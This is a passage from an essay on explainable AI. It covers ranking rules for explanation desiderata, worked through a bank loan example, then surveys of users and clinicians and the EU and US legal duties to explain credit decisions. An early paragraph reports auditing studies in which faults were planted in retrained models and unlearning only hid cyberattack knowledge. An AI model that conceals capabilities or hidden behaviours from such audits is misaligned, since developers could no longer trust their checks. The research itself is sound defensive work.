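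The case for fuller reverse-engineering is stronger when nobody knows what to look for. A probe needs labelled examples of what it detects, and none exist for a fault nobody has thought of. A benchmark made of known problems will also tend to favour tools that find known problems. Supporters of fuller reverse-engineering can fairly say that a tool's success on today's tasks is weak evidence that it will find the faults that worry them most. But someone could use the same argument to defend a method that never finds anything, so supporters still need a test that the method could fail.

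Researchers can make such a test by planting a fault in a model and giving the model to an auditor who doesn't know what the fault is. Shone and Dunlap report that neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in deliberately retrained models. This is a concrete task, so it meets DeepMind's standard, but success depends on learning something true about the inside of the network.

They also studied "unlearning", in which developers train a model to forget hazardous knowledge, in this case about cyberattacks. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, and examining the neurons helped to show how. The models answered fewer questions correctly after this training, so a developer who checked only their answers would have concluded that the knowledge was gone.

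## How desiderata are ranked against one another

Some researchers who study the inside of language models rank usefulness on concrete tasks first, and others rank fidelity first. Ranking fidelity first might mean that no gain in usefulness can make up for even a small loss of fidelity, or only that fidelity gets the largest weight. So two people who agree on the ranking and on how well each explanation scores can still choose different explanations.

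### Four ranking rules

Suppose the bank adopts a much more complex loan model and tests three explanations of it. Fidelity is the share of applicants for whom the explanation predicts the model's decision. Understandability is the share of customers who can apply the explanation correctly to an invented case. Usefulness is the share of refused applicants who can use the explanation to work out a change that would get them a loan.

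| Explanation | Fidelity | Understandability | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.98 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| B | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| C | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.90 |

Under *strict priority* for fidelity, the bank picks the explanation with the highest fidelity and uses the other scores only to break ties. It therefore picks A, which most customers can't apply, and would do so even if A's fidelity were 0.901, barely above B's. The bank could instead treat fidelity scores within 0.10 of each other as tied and choose the more useful explanation, in which case it would prefer B to A. But its preferences may then be circular. Suppose a fourth explanation, D, has a fidelity of 0.81 and a usefulness of 0.80. The bank would prefer D to B and B to A for their usefulness, but A to D for its fidelity.

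With a *minimum threshold*, the bank rejects every explanation below a certain fidelity and picks the most useful of the rest. A floor of 0.85 rules out C, so B wins, as it would with any floor above 0.70 and up to 0.90. The drawback is that, with a floor of 0.85, an explanation with a fidelity of 0.84 loses to B however useful it is.

In a *weighted sum*, the bank multiplies each score by a weight and adds up the results. Equal weights give A 0.56, B 0.75 and C 0.85, so C wins. If fidelity has weight w and the other two desiderata share the rest equally, the totals are:

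- A: 0.35 + 0.63w
- B: 0.675 + 0.225w
- C: 0.925 − 0.225w

C ranks first when w is below about 0.56, B ranks first from there up to about 0.80, and A ranks first above that. Someone who gives fidelity half of the total weight, twice as much as either of the others, would still choose C, the least faithful explanation.

Under a *dependency*, one desideratum has value only if another is met. Suppose usefulness counts only when fidelity is at least 0.85. C's usefulness is then zero, and with equal weights A scores 0.56, B 0.75 and C 0.55, so B ranks first. Unlike a minimum threshold, a dependency does not rule C out. If C were the only explanation available, the bank could still publish it for its other merits.

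### Problems with adding up scores

The effect of a weight depends on how the scores are scaled. Analysts often rescale each set of scores so that the worst option gets 0 and the best gets 1. In the example, this makes the fidelity gap between A and C, originally 0.28, count as much as the understandability gap, originally 0.65. If fidelity has half the weight, rescaling changes which option ranks first from C to B.

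The scores may also overlap. An explanation that misleads refused applicants already loses points for usefulness, so a separate fidelity score counts some of its errors twice, which gives fidelity extra weight. Splitting another desideratum reduces fidelity's weight. If the bank replaces its understandability score with separate scores for clarity and brevity, and weights all four scores equally, fidelity's share of the total falls from a third to a quarter.

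*Extended Empirical Validation of the Explainability Solution Space* (2026) describes a way to choose an explanation method with weighted sums. Analysts rate each method from 1 to 5 on seven properties, then combine the ratings into three scores that reflect the needs of different stakeholders:

- 0.6 × auditability + 0.4 × traceability
- 0.6 × comprehensibility + 0.4 × actionability
- 0.5 × fidelity + 0.4 × debugging + 0.1 × efficiency

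Before any adjustment for context, a different method ranks highest on each score. Rules extracted from the model get 5.0 on the first, counterfactuals get 5.0 on the second, and SHAP gets 4.9 on the third.

Fidelity does not affect the scores for comprehensibility and actionability. If the fidelity rating for counterfactuals fell from 4 to 1, they would still score a perfect 5.0 on both, even though the changes they recommended would often fail. Making actionability depend on fidelity would prevent this, because actionability would count only when the recommended changes work.

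*Multi-criteria Rank-based Aggregation for Explainable AI* (Chatterjee, Colombo and Raimundo, 2025) combines the results of several explanation methods, taking account of their complexity, faithfulness and stability. Of the decision rules it compares, a weighted sum and a rule called TOPSIS worked best. TOPSIS favours options close to an imaginary one with the best score on every criterion and far from one with the worst. With equal weights, TOPSIS also picks C in the bank's example. Such rules make a choice consistent, but someone still has to decide how much each desideratum matters.

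### Faithfulness in every use

Krutský and colleagues prioritise six desiderata without numerical weights. They call faithfulness essential in every use and an unfaithful explanation "useless at best". The priority of the other five depends on what the AI system does and who wants the explanation.

Their example is a system that watches students through a camera during an exam and estimates whether they are cheating. A school that is considering the system would draw up its list as follows:

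1. Faithfulness is on the list from the start.
2. The system's main effect is surveillance, so the school adds intuitiveness, because students should be able to understand decisions about them.
3. The school wants to compare the system's decisions with what its staff know about spotting cheats. It therefore adds verifiability, which lets staff make the comparison, and robustness, because an expert's judgement wouldn't change with a tiny change in the image.
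4. The school looks for the method that meets the most desiderata on the list and works with the system's technology.

If the system is a single neural network that works directly on the images, the school may have to use saliency maps, and should look for the most robust of the methods that are faithful to the network. If nobody has built the system yet, developers could use one model to extract facial features and another to evaluate them, which would make counterfactual explanations practical.

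Which desiderata matter depends on the audience as well as the application. A student accused of cheating wants to know how to change the decision, so the explanation should be intuitive and actionable. For a bank's loan model, verifiability and actionability matter whatever the audience. Refused applicants also need intuitiveness, and auditors also need scalability because audits have to cover models of every size.

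The fourth step conflicts with the first. A method that was robust, verifiable and intuitive but unfaithful would meet three of the school's four desiderata, and would rank above a faithful method that met only one of the other three. If faithfulness is essential, the school has to treat it as a minimum threshold and check it before counting the rest.

Krutský and colleagues don't say how high the threshold for faithfulness should be. It can't be complete faithfulness as they use the term. They say an explanation that covers only part of a model can count as unfaithful about the rest, but they also describe counterfactuals as faithful, even though these leave out almost all of the model.

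### Dependency graphs

Zhang and colleagues object to treating desiderata as independent and equally important. In their view, high-level goals such as trust and accountability rely on more basic properties such as faithfulness and robustness. They draw these relations as a graph, in which an arrow from one desideratum to another means that people can't meaningfully pursue the second until they have satisfied the first.

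One of their graphs is for people who oversee an AI system while it is in use, and who have to reject malicious inputs and correct the system's errors. Zhang and colleagues build it by working backwards:

1. The final goals are responsibility and performance.
2. To be responsible for outcomes, an overseer has to know enough about the situation, be able to affect the outcome, have control over her own actions, and have intentions that suit her role.
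3. Explanations support this if they are understandable, fit the context, arrive in time, and help her to act and stay in control.
4. These qualities presuppose more basic ones, such as explanation methods that are accessible and let her monitor the system. Faithfulness belongs at this basic level.

Performance depends on security and safety. These depend on the AI system's robustness, which in turn depends on the robustness of its explanations.

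The case for including faithfulness is strong. Suppose a loan officer can overrule the bank's model, and an explanation attributes a refusal to the applicant's debt when the model relied on the applicant's address. However well the officer understands the explanation, she will check the debt instead of the address, and a clearer explanation would only make her more confident in her mistake.

The last arrow in the performance chain is less convincing, because a model can withstand unusual or malicious inputs without anyone explaining it. Stable explanations may still help engineers find its weaknesses. Zhang and colleagues say both graphs reflect their own judgement, and invite others to propose alternatives.

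A dependency graph also doesn't show which desideratum is most important. Faithfulness comes early in the graph because other desiderata depend on it, but it isn't enough by itself. Speith and Langer (2023), in *A New Perspective on Evaluation Methods for Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, describe a similar chain, in which an explanation provides information, the information helps people understand the system, and this understanding affects desiderata such as trust. Explanation A fails at the second step for most of the bank's customers because they can't understand it.

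Speith and Langer recommend measuring every step. Fidelity scores don't show whether anyone understood the explanation, and trust ratings don't show whether understanding produced the trust. Researchers often measure only some of these steps. *Explainable AI in Clinical Decision Support Systems* reviewed 62 studies of medical AI, of which 16 measured fidelity and nine collected clinicians' ratings of trust or agreement. Only 18 reported any validation by clinicians.

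Some evaluations test the desiderata in a fixed order. *Evaluating Explainability* (2025), a preprint from researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration, presents a framework for medical imaging that checks consistency first, then plausibility, fidelity and usefulness. It says that only studies with medical professionals can assess usefulness, so it makes sense to leave this expensive test until last. Putting plausibility before fidelity is riskier, because evaluators who discarded every implausible explanation at the second step would lose faithful explanations of faulty models, such as the pneumonia model that treated asthma as a sign of low risk.

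### How much fidelity a dependency requires

An arrow from faithfulness to usefulness does not specify how much faithfulness is needed. The table shows how much the usefulness of the bank's three explanations would be worth under different readings of the arrow.

| When usefulness counts | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only if fidelity is 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only if fidelity is at least 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0 |
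| In proportion to fidelity | 0.39 | 0.54 | 0.63 |

Requiring full fidelity is too strict because it would make every approximation worthless, when even the job rule was good enough for the job-centre adviser's clients who had no job. Counting usefulness in proportion to fidelity is too lenient because C gets most of the credit for its usefulness whether or not its errors affect the people who rely on it.

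Zhang and colleagues describe their arrows as "minimal conditions", which suggests that an explanation needs only a sufficient level of fidelity. But an overall score can't show whether that level has been reached. In Lakkaraju and Bastani's bail experiment, two explanations had almost the same score, but one hid the model's use of race and gender. An explanation should therefore be faithful about the facts that a person will rely on. If a bank refuses an applicant, the explanation has to predict her refusal and be right about any change it recommends. Among explanations that do both, the bank can choose the one she will find easiest to understand.

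*Position* (2026), which argues that explainability research needs firmer foundations, takes a similar view of completeness. An explanation has to cover enough of the relevant behaviour for its intended use, and researchers should say what it covers and why that is enough.

The meaning of a numerical floor also depends on how researchers measure fidelity. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) points out that the many measures in use aren't equivalent and that choosing among them needs its own justification. "At least 0.85" could mean agreement on real applicants, agreement on hypothetical ones, or something else.

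*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that researchers should stop treating plausibility and faithfulness as the main objectives for explanations that language models write of their own answers. It proposes more emphasis on actionability, meaning whether an explanation helps people make informed decisions and act on them. The paper offers no experimental evidence, but the proposal is reasonable when the action doesn't depend on how the model reached its answer. A list of considerations that the model never used may still help someone compare two mortgages, but someone appealing against a refusal needs to know which considerations the model used.

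### Experts and investors rate twelve criteria

These frameworks reflect their designers' judgements. Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts*, instead surveyed 35 experts on explainable AI, nearly all of them researchers, and 32 online workers with experience of financial investment. Both groups rated how important twelve criteria were for different purposes, from 1 (not important) to 5 (very important).

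Each expert considered one of five applications, such as lending, hiring or medical diagnosis. The ratings differed significantly by purpose but not by application. The investors considered only an AI system that advised on personal investments. Because most of them knew little about explainable AI, Liao and colleagues first taught them the criteria with examples and admitted only those who passed at least half of the twelve exercises.

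Faithfulness came first overall, with an average rating of 4.31. Openness about the explanation's limits followed at 4.27, and communicating the AI's uncertainty at 4.20. Comprehensibility received 3.96 and compactness only 3.22, though the order varied with the purpose.

| Purpose | Top criterion | Place and rating of faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Auditing the model | faithfulness | 1st, 4.66 |
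| Improving the model (experts only) | faithfulness | 1st, 4.61 |
| Learning about the subject | stability | 2nd, 4.24 |
| Making a decision | uncertainty | 3rd, 4.22 |
| Adjusting the system | openness about limits | 3rd, 4.31 |
| Judging what the system can do | comprehensibility | 4th, 4.10 |

Liao and colleagues conclude that people will compromise on faithfulness for some purposes, such as judging what a system can do. The evidence for this is weaker than faithfulness's drop from first place to fourth suggests. Comprehensibility scored only 0.14 points higher than faithfulness (4.24 against 4.10), and Liao and colleagues still placed faithfulness in the top group because, with so few participants, they couldn't clearly separate it from the leader.

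One expert defended the compromise by saying that leaving out some details may help newcomers. That is a reason to accept incomplete explanations, but not false ones. The ratings fit this reading, since completeness scored only 3.45 for judging what a system can do and 4.28 for auditing.

The low rating for compactness weakens the argument that an approximation is justified just because it is short. People cared more about whether they could understand an explanation than about its length. The investors rated compactness even lower than the experts did (2.98 against 3.45), but they rated personalisation, one form of adaptability, higher (3.88 against 3.14).

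The survey leaves out trust because Liao and colleagues asked about properties of explanations, not their effects. Participants could give 5 to both faithfulness and comprehensibility, so the ratings don't show how much of one they would give up for the other.

Liao and colleagues suggest basing the weights in a weighted sum on their importance ratings. If an auditor used the ratings directly as weights, faithfulness would make up about 11% of the total, because it would share the weight with eleven other criteria. An explanation with no faithfulness and perfect scores on everything else would get about 89%, which is surely not what the people who rated faithfulness 4.66 for auditing intended.

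### What laypeople choose

Lensen's master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *How interpretable is explainable?* (2023), compared experts with laypeople. He asked 12 experts for the five most important factors in making AI explanations interpretable, and converted their answers into weights from 1 to 5. Trustworthiness got 5.0, comprehensiveness 4.5 and relevance 4.0, while "model fidelity" and simplicity each got 3.0.

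These weights are separate, but the factors they rate influence each other. In the version of his framework that the experts reviewed, model fidelity helps increase trustworthiness, so an expert who put trustworthiness first might have wanted fidelity as a means to it. The gap between 5.0 and 3.0 therefore doesn't show that the experts would trade one for the other.

Lensen surveyed 204 people online about an imaginary app that diagnoses illnesses from symptoms, and analysed 157 of the responses. In each of six sets, participants ranked three explanations by how understandable and how satisfying they were. In one set, 59.5% called the most comprehensive explanation the hardest to understand, but 49.0% called it the most satisfying, so the ranking depended on which question participants were asked.

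In another set, 67.4% of respondents found an explanation with high "explanation fidelity" and low "model fidelity" the most understandable, and 59.1% found it the most satisfying. In response, Lensen swapped the weights of the two factors, which reduced the weight of model fidelity from 3.0 to 1.5. He also swapped the weights of trustworthiness and relevance, after about 70% preferred a relevant explanation to a trustworthy one.

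The thesis doesn't show that laypeople are indifferent to fidelity. It defines model fidelity in one place as how well the model's output matches reality, and in another as how accurately an explanation represents the model. It defines explanation fidelity sometimes as faithfulness to the real-world context and sometimes as the quality of the explanation. Participants also saw only short texts from an imaginary app, so they chose the ones they liked without being able to check whether any matched a model. Swapping two weights assumes that the original values were correct but in the wrong order.

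A larger study has the same limitation. In *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (2025), 524 of 698 participants cited properties of the explanations as reasons for preferring one style to another. The words they used most were "easy" (126 times), "clear" (66), "relevant" (38), "specific" (36) and "detailed" (34). Readers can judge all of these qualities from the text alone, but they can't judge fidelity that way, so its absence from the top five may mean that people took it for granted.

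### What clinicians say

Recent surveys and interviews with clinicians don't produce a common ranking. In *Responsible Clinical AI in Dentistry*, a Romanian survey, 87.8% of respondents said they wouldn't trust an AI recommendation whose reasoning they couldn't verify. They gave clear explanations a median importance rating of 10 (interquartile range 8 to 10).

*Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications for computerised interpretation* reports interviews with clinicians about AI that reads electrocardiograms. Most didn't particularly want to know how an algorithm reached its decision, as long as the algorithm was highly accurate. One said, "I actually want to know less," because staff already had too much to deal with. Others pointed out that their own readings relied partly on instinct.

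The questions may explain much of this difference. Respondents have little reason to give explanations a low importance rating when they don't have to give anything up for them. The electrocardiogram clinicians were imagining an algorithm with guaranteed accuracy, which removes one of the main reasons to check its reasoning. *Designing Explainable AI for Healthcare Reviews* (2026) similarly found that people wanted explanations to be both understandable and faithful, without unacceptable losses in performance. This finding does little to help designers who can't provide all three decide which to give up.

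In interviews for *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, seven clinicians wanted explanations to fit their own mental model, and a senior doctor favoured one method because "it fits with my ground truth". Four wanted plausible explanations that could reinforce or challenge their view. A doctor who rejects explanations that don't fit may miss faithful ones that reveal a fault in the model.

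Averages can also hide disagreement. In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, clinicians rated three explanation methods for understandability and actionability. The two ratings were generally correlated, so a weighted sum including both would partly count the same thing twice. But no two clinicians reached even moderate agreement about any of the methods. A hospital that adopted the method with the best average rating could still give many of its clinicians one they found hard to use.

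### Making people choose

Researchers can learn more about trade-offs by making people choose between options that each have a drawback. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026) does this with a conjoint experiment, in which each participant made eight choices between two hiring systems that varied at random in six ways. One system might wrongly reject about 10% of qualified applicants and give no explanation, while the other might wrongly reject about 30% but give a meaningful explanation. From these choices, researchers can calculate how much an explanation raises the chance that people pick a system, and compare this with the effect of a lower error rate.

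The experiment compares having an explanation with having none, so it doesn't measure how much people value fidelity. A similar experiment could measure this by asking participants to choose between a one-line explanation that is wrong about one applicant in eight and a longer one that is always right. Researchers could then vary the error rate and the length to find out when people switch from one to the other.

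How highly people rate a quality in a survey may not predict what they do at work. The experts in Liao and colleagues' survey rated faithfulness above everything else, but few of the data scientists in Krishna and colleagues' study proposed using fidelity to settle conflicts between explanations. The two groups did different jobs, so this comparison doesn't prove that anyone acts against their stated priorities.

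### What a popular ranking can justify

Surveys are good evidence on some questions. Customers know better than the bank whether they find an explanation clear, and experts and investors differed over personalisation, which shows that designers can be wrong about what users want. If two explanations are equally faithful about everything that matters to a customer, her preference for one is a good reason to choose it.

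Other questions don't depend on people's preferences. If an applicant asks whether paying off a debt would get her a loan, a wrong answer would mislead her even if every customer had rated actionability above faithfulness. For advice of this kind, a dependency is more defensible than a weighted sum because the advice's value depends on whether it is true.

If people applying under the original loan model voted on the job rule, most might choose it because it is short, and outvote the applicant it misinforms. Zhang and colleagues warn against trading off ethical obligations against technical scores without a moral argument for doing so. A large majority for the short rule would show that the bank's customers like it, but the bank would still need to justify giving this applicant a false account of its decision.

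## What the law puts first

A bank that gives a refused applicant a false account of its decision may also be breaking the law. The European Union and the United States both require lenders to explain certain refusals, and both specify qualities the explanation must have. Each quality works like a minimum threshold, so a lender can't make up for failing one by doing well on another.

### A refused phone contract

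The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people rights over decisions that a computer makes alone and that significantly affect them. One is the right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union explained what this phrase requires.

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit-rating company Dun & Bradstreet found that she wasn't creditworthy. When she asked for an explanation, the company sent her a score and said it had given "equal weighting" to certain socio-demographic data about her. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this didn't let her understand how the company had arrived at the score. The score also showed her credit standing as very good, so the explanation, like the job rule, predicted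 approval for someone who had been refused.

A court in Vienna then had to decide exactly what the company had to tell her. It appointed an expert, who said the company should disclose CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted the company to list the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check the company's answer. The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice whether the GDPR required this much.

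The Court of Justice replied that the company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to CK's data, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is concise and intelligible enough. The Court reasoned that the right to an explanation exists to let people contest automated decisions, which they can't do effectively without understanding the reasons for them. A company also can't avoid explaining a system because it is complex.

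The Court left the form of the explanation open, but suggested that the Vienna court could find it sufficient for the company to tell CK how much the result would have changed if the personal data had been different. This is close to a counterfactual explanation.

### How much approximation the judgment permits

The judgment lets companies leave out a great deal, but they can't describe a procedure they didn't use. If Dun & Bradstreet's real assessment of CK differed from the one it had described to her, the company has to explain how it reached the real one.

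The job rule would therefore fail as an explanation for the applicant with a job, debt and a short credit history. The no-debt rule predicts her refusal, but it leaves out her credit history, and the Court also requires that people can understand which of their personal data the system used. The bank could instead write: "We considered your job, debt and credit history. We would have approved you without the debt or with a longer history." This is short and true, and it seems to meet every requirement in the judgment.

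The judgment is less clear about a surrogate that gives the right decisions by a different method, as the written loan rule does for a model that adds up points. A strict reading of "procedure actually applied" would rule it out. But the Court's suggestion concerns only how the result changes with the data, which the written rule gets right. The judgment doesn't mention surrogates or set a minimum fidelity, so later cases will have to settle this. A bank that can run its model on altered data can follow the Court's suggestion without a surrogate, so it has little excuse for giving a false answer.

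The Court also doesn't say what to do when its requirements conflict. If a model uses thousands of facts about a person, a full list wouldn't be concise, but a short selection might leave out the one she needs to correct.

The Vienna court had worried that the right would be useless if companies could give incorrect information. The Court of Justice didn't give CK a right to see other people's scores to check her own. If a company thinks an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must show the material to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. The authority or court may therefore see far more than the applicant, and so be better placed to test whether her explanation is faithful. The Court also held that the GDPR doesn't allow a general exclusion like the one in Austrian law, which normally denied access whenever it would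 reveal a trade secret.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, adds a right to an explanation that also covers decisions in which a person takes part. Bringas Colmenarejo, State and Comandé (2025), in *How should an explanation be?*, set out its conditions. Under Article 86, someone can ask for an explanation if:

- an organisation made a decision about her on the basis of a high-risk AI system's output;
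- the system is one of those listed in Annex III of the Act, which covers areas such as employment, education and essential services (including credit), except that systems for critical infrastructure don't count;
- the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on her, which she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights.

The organisation that used the system must then give her "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it. It therefore matters most where the GDPR may not apply, such as when a loan officer refuses an applicant after seeing a model's score.

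Article 86 requires an explanation of the decision, whereas fidelity concerns the model. If the loan officer's own doubts about the applicant also influenced the decision, a perfectly faithful account of the model would leave out part of the reason for it. The words "main elements" allow omissions, as the GDPR does. Article 86 has no equivalent of "actually applied", but a false explanation would hardly be meaningful, and according to the Act's introductory text, people should be able to use the explanation to exercise their rights.

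The right's starting date has become uncertain. According to *Article 86* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, it was due to apply from 2 August 2026. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The law firm Cuatrecasas reports in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* that the rules for high-risk systems listed in Annex III now apply from 2 December 2027. But the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte notes in *Digital Omnibus AI* that the Act's general starting date is still 2 August 2026, and the online guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* doesn't include Article 86 among the eleven changes it lists.

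The right has therefore arguably applied since August 2026. But it concerns high-risk systems, so it may not begin until the rules for those systems do. A refused applicant can be confident of having it only from December 2027.

### Whether the Act requires explanation methods

Krutský and colleagues note that researchers disagree about whether the AI Act requires methods from explainable AI. Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues argue that several duties in the Act together create a "quasi-general obligation" to make AI systems interpretable and explainable. High-risk systems must be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret their output, and the people overseeing them must be able to understand the systems' abilities and limits. Organisations also have duties concerning AI literacy, the knowledge people need to use AI systems sensibly. But Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues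 acknowledge that the Act doesn't specify which explanation method to use and gives few details of what an explanation should look like.

The argument from literacy has since weakened. The original Act required organisations to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy, while the amended version only requires them to take measures to support it. A bank could do this by training its staff, without explaining any individual decision.

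The Act requires certain results but does not specify the method. A bank that uses a short points scheme could explain its decisions by showing people the scheme. A bank that uses a large neural network would need some method to identify the main elements of a decision, even if it only reran the network on altered data. Whether the Act requires an explanation method therefore depends largely on the bank's choice of model. Krutský and colleagues add that organisations have reasons to use such methods even without a legal duty. Auditors need to understand how a system works, and an explanation can help an organisation that is being sued show what caused the harm.

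### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans discrimination in lending and entitles refused applicants to a statement of specific reasons. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the statement to give the principal reasons. A lender can't just say that the applicant failed to reach the qualifying score.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which issues Regulation B, gives more detail in its official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*. The reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", and a lender that uses a scoring system can't leave out any factor that was a principal reason. The lender must give the real reason, such as the age of the applicant's car, even if she can't see how it relates to repaying a loan. But it doesn't have to say how or why a factor counted against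 her, so "length of residence" is enough. The commentary sets no number of reasons but says more than four are unlikely to help.

It also accepts various ways of choosing the reasons. A lender can compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average among applicants who only just passed, or among all applicants, and report the factors on which she fell furthest short. The table shows both comparisons for the applicant with a job, debt and a short history, using the points scheme from earlier (two for a job, one for each of the other advantages, three to pass).

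| Factor | Her points | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| No debt | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Long history | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Both methods select debt and credit history, which are the right reasons in her case, but they can work less well for other people. An applicant with no job, no debt and a short credit history falls short on employment and credit history under both methods, so the bank might list both as reasons. That notice would accurately report the factors the bank scored and satisfy the commentary, but it would be bad advice, because the model refuses everyone without a job, however long their credit history.

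Both methods also assume that each factor has its own score. A neural network doesn't score factors separately, so a lender using one has to estimate each factor's contribution with a method such as SHAP. The accuracy of the stated reasons then depends on the fidelity of that method.

### The withdrawn guidance on approximations

CFPB Circular 2022-03, *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022), says that lenders can't use complex algorithms if doing so prevents them from giving specific and accurate reasons, and that failing to understand their own model is no defence. An endnote adds that post hoc explanations "approximate models" and that lenders relying on them must be able to validate the accuracy of the approximations, which may not be possible with less interpretable models. The circular also cites a rule that if the real reason for a refusal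 isn't on the sample form, the lender can't tick the closest one instead.

The circular puts accurate reasons ahead of the model's predictive performance. Rudin suggested a law that would ban a black box only where an equally accurate interpretable model exists. The circular is stricter in that a lender that can't give accurate reasons has to give up the black box even if every alternative predicts worse. It is more lenient in that it allows a black box whose explanations the lender has validated, even if an interpretable model would do as well. It doesn't specify how accurate an approximation has to be or how to validate one.

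The CFPB withdrew the circular on 12 May 2025, along with 66 other guidance documents. In its notice, *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), the agency says that it is cutting back enforcement and now wants to issue guidance only where this is necessary and reduces the burden on companies. It objects that much of the withdrawn guidance went beyond the law, but makes no specific criticism of this circular. It calls the withdrawals "not necessarily final", though the circular remains on its list of *Withdrawn Guidance*.

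The withdrawal didn't change the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, Regulation B or the official commentary, so lenders still have to describe accurately the factors they used. But there is no longer an official statement in force on how this requirement applies to post hoc explanations. A court could reach the same conclusion from the wording of the regulation, since a lender that can't check an approximation can't know whether its stated reasons are accurate.

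### The same applicant under both laws

The table shows how the GDPR and Regulation B would probably treat four answers the bank could give the applicant with a job, debt and a short history if its model had refused her without human involvement.

| What the bank tells her | GDPR | Regulation B |
|---|---|---|
| "We approve people with a job." | Fails, because the bank didn't apply this rule | Fails, because it gives no reason for refusing her |
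| "We refused you because of your debt." | Doubtful, because it hides the use of her credit history | Fails, because it leaves out a principal reason |
| "Debt; length of credit history." | Doubtful, because it doesn't show how these facts affected the result | Passes |
| "We would have approved you without the debt or with a longer history." | Probably passes, if the bank adds that it considered her job | Passes |

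The GDPR puts more weight on whether the applicant can understand the explanation, while Regulation B puts more on accuracy about a few reasons, even if some of them may puzzle her. This difference affects what a lender may leave out, but neither law allows a lender to give a false reason because it is easier to understand or more reassuring. Explanations under both laws are also meant to be useful. Under the GDPR, they are meant to enable people to contest decisions, and the US rules are meant to help applicants improve their credit or correct mistakes, as well as to discourage discrimination.

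Rao recommends setting a permitted error rate for a stated set of inputs, but neither law does so. Omitting one makes sense for a right that belongs to each applicant, because an explanation method that is right 98% of the time doesn't help someone in the other 2%. But a lender with a large neural network can't check every possible case, and neither law specifies how much testing is enough.

### Where legal and technical lists conflict

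Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues compare five technical desiderata with five legal ones. The technical ones are complexity, fidelity, accuracy (how often the explanation's predictions match real outcomes), robustness, and homogeneity (whether fidelity is the same for different groups of people). The legal ones are:

- normativity, meaning that the explanation contains what the relevant laws require;
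- purposefulness, meaning that it serves the aims of those laws;
- truthfulness;
- intelligibility;
- accessibility, meaning that people can easily obtain it.

They recommend using normativity and purposefulness to choose an explanation method, then checking the result against the other legal desiderata and the technical ones. The final step is to check whether the explanation still serves the law's aims. The law's purpose therefore comes first, and fidelity is one of the tests an explanation must pass.

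They link intelligibility to low complexity, and truthfulness to the other four technical desiderata. They define truthful information as both accurate and complete, which creates the clearest conflict, between truthfulness and intelligibility, because complete information may be too long to understand. They also say that the fidelity of a post hoc explanation always stays below one, so on their definition no such explanation could be fully truthful. This is too pessimistic, because a counterfactual that the bank has tested on its model is exactly true, though far from complete. Courts can't demand full completeness, since the Court of Justice has rejected a description of every step as too long. Truthfulness is easier to reconcile with intelligibility if it means saying nothing false.

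Truthfulness also can't require both fidelity and accuracy when the model is wrong, because a faithful explanation repeats the model's mistakes. The official commentary on Regulation B gives priority to fidelity by requiring lenders to give their actual reasons, even when it is unclear how those reasons relate to creditworthiness.

An average fidelity score may not satisfy the law because it can hide a lack of homogeneity, meaning that explanations are less faithful for some groups than for others. Suppose an explanation matches the model for 99% of 900 majority applicants and 80% of 100 minority applicants. Its overall fidelity is 97.1%, but one in five minority applicants gets an explanation that is wrong about their decision.

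Some legal requirements have no technical counterpart. Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues distinguish explaining a decision from justifying it, which means showing that it was lawful. The explanation "We refused you because of your ethnic group" could be perfectly faithful and easy to understand, but the decision would still be illegal.

Counterability (the chance to object) and constancy (a storable explanation), two of the properties that Fresz and colleagues took from legal practice, are also of this kind. Krutský and colleagues left both out of their six desiderata. They excluded constancy because a computer can save any explanation. Leaving out counterability is reasonable for comparing methods, but the Court of Justice treats contesting the decision as the main purpose of the right to an explanation. An applicant can't contest a decision if the bank has no procedure for hearing her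 objection, however well its explanation method scores on the six desiderata.
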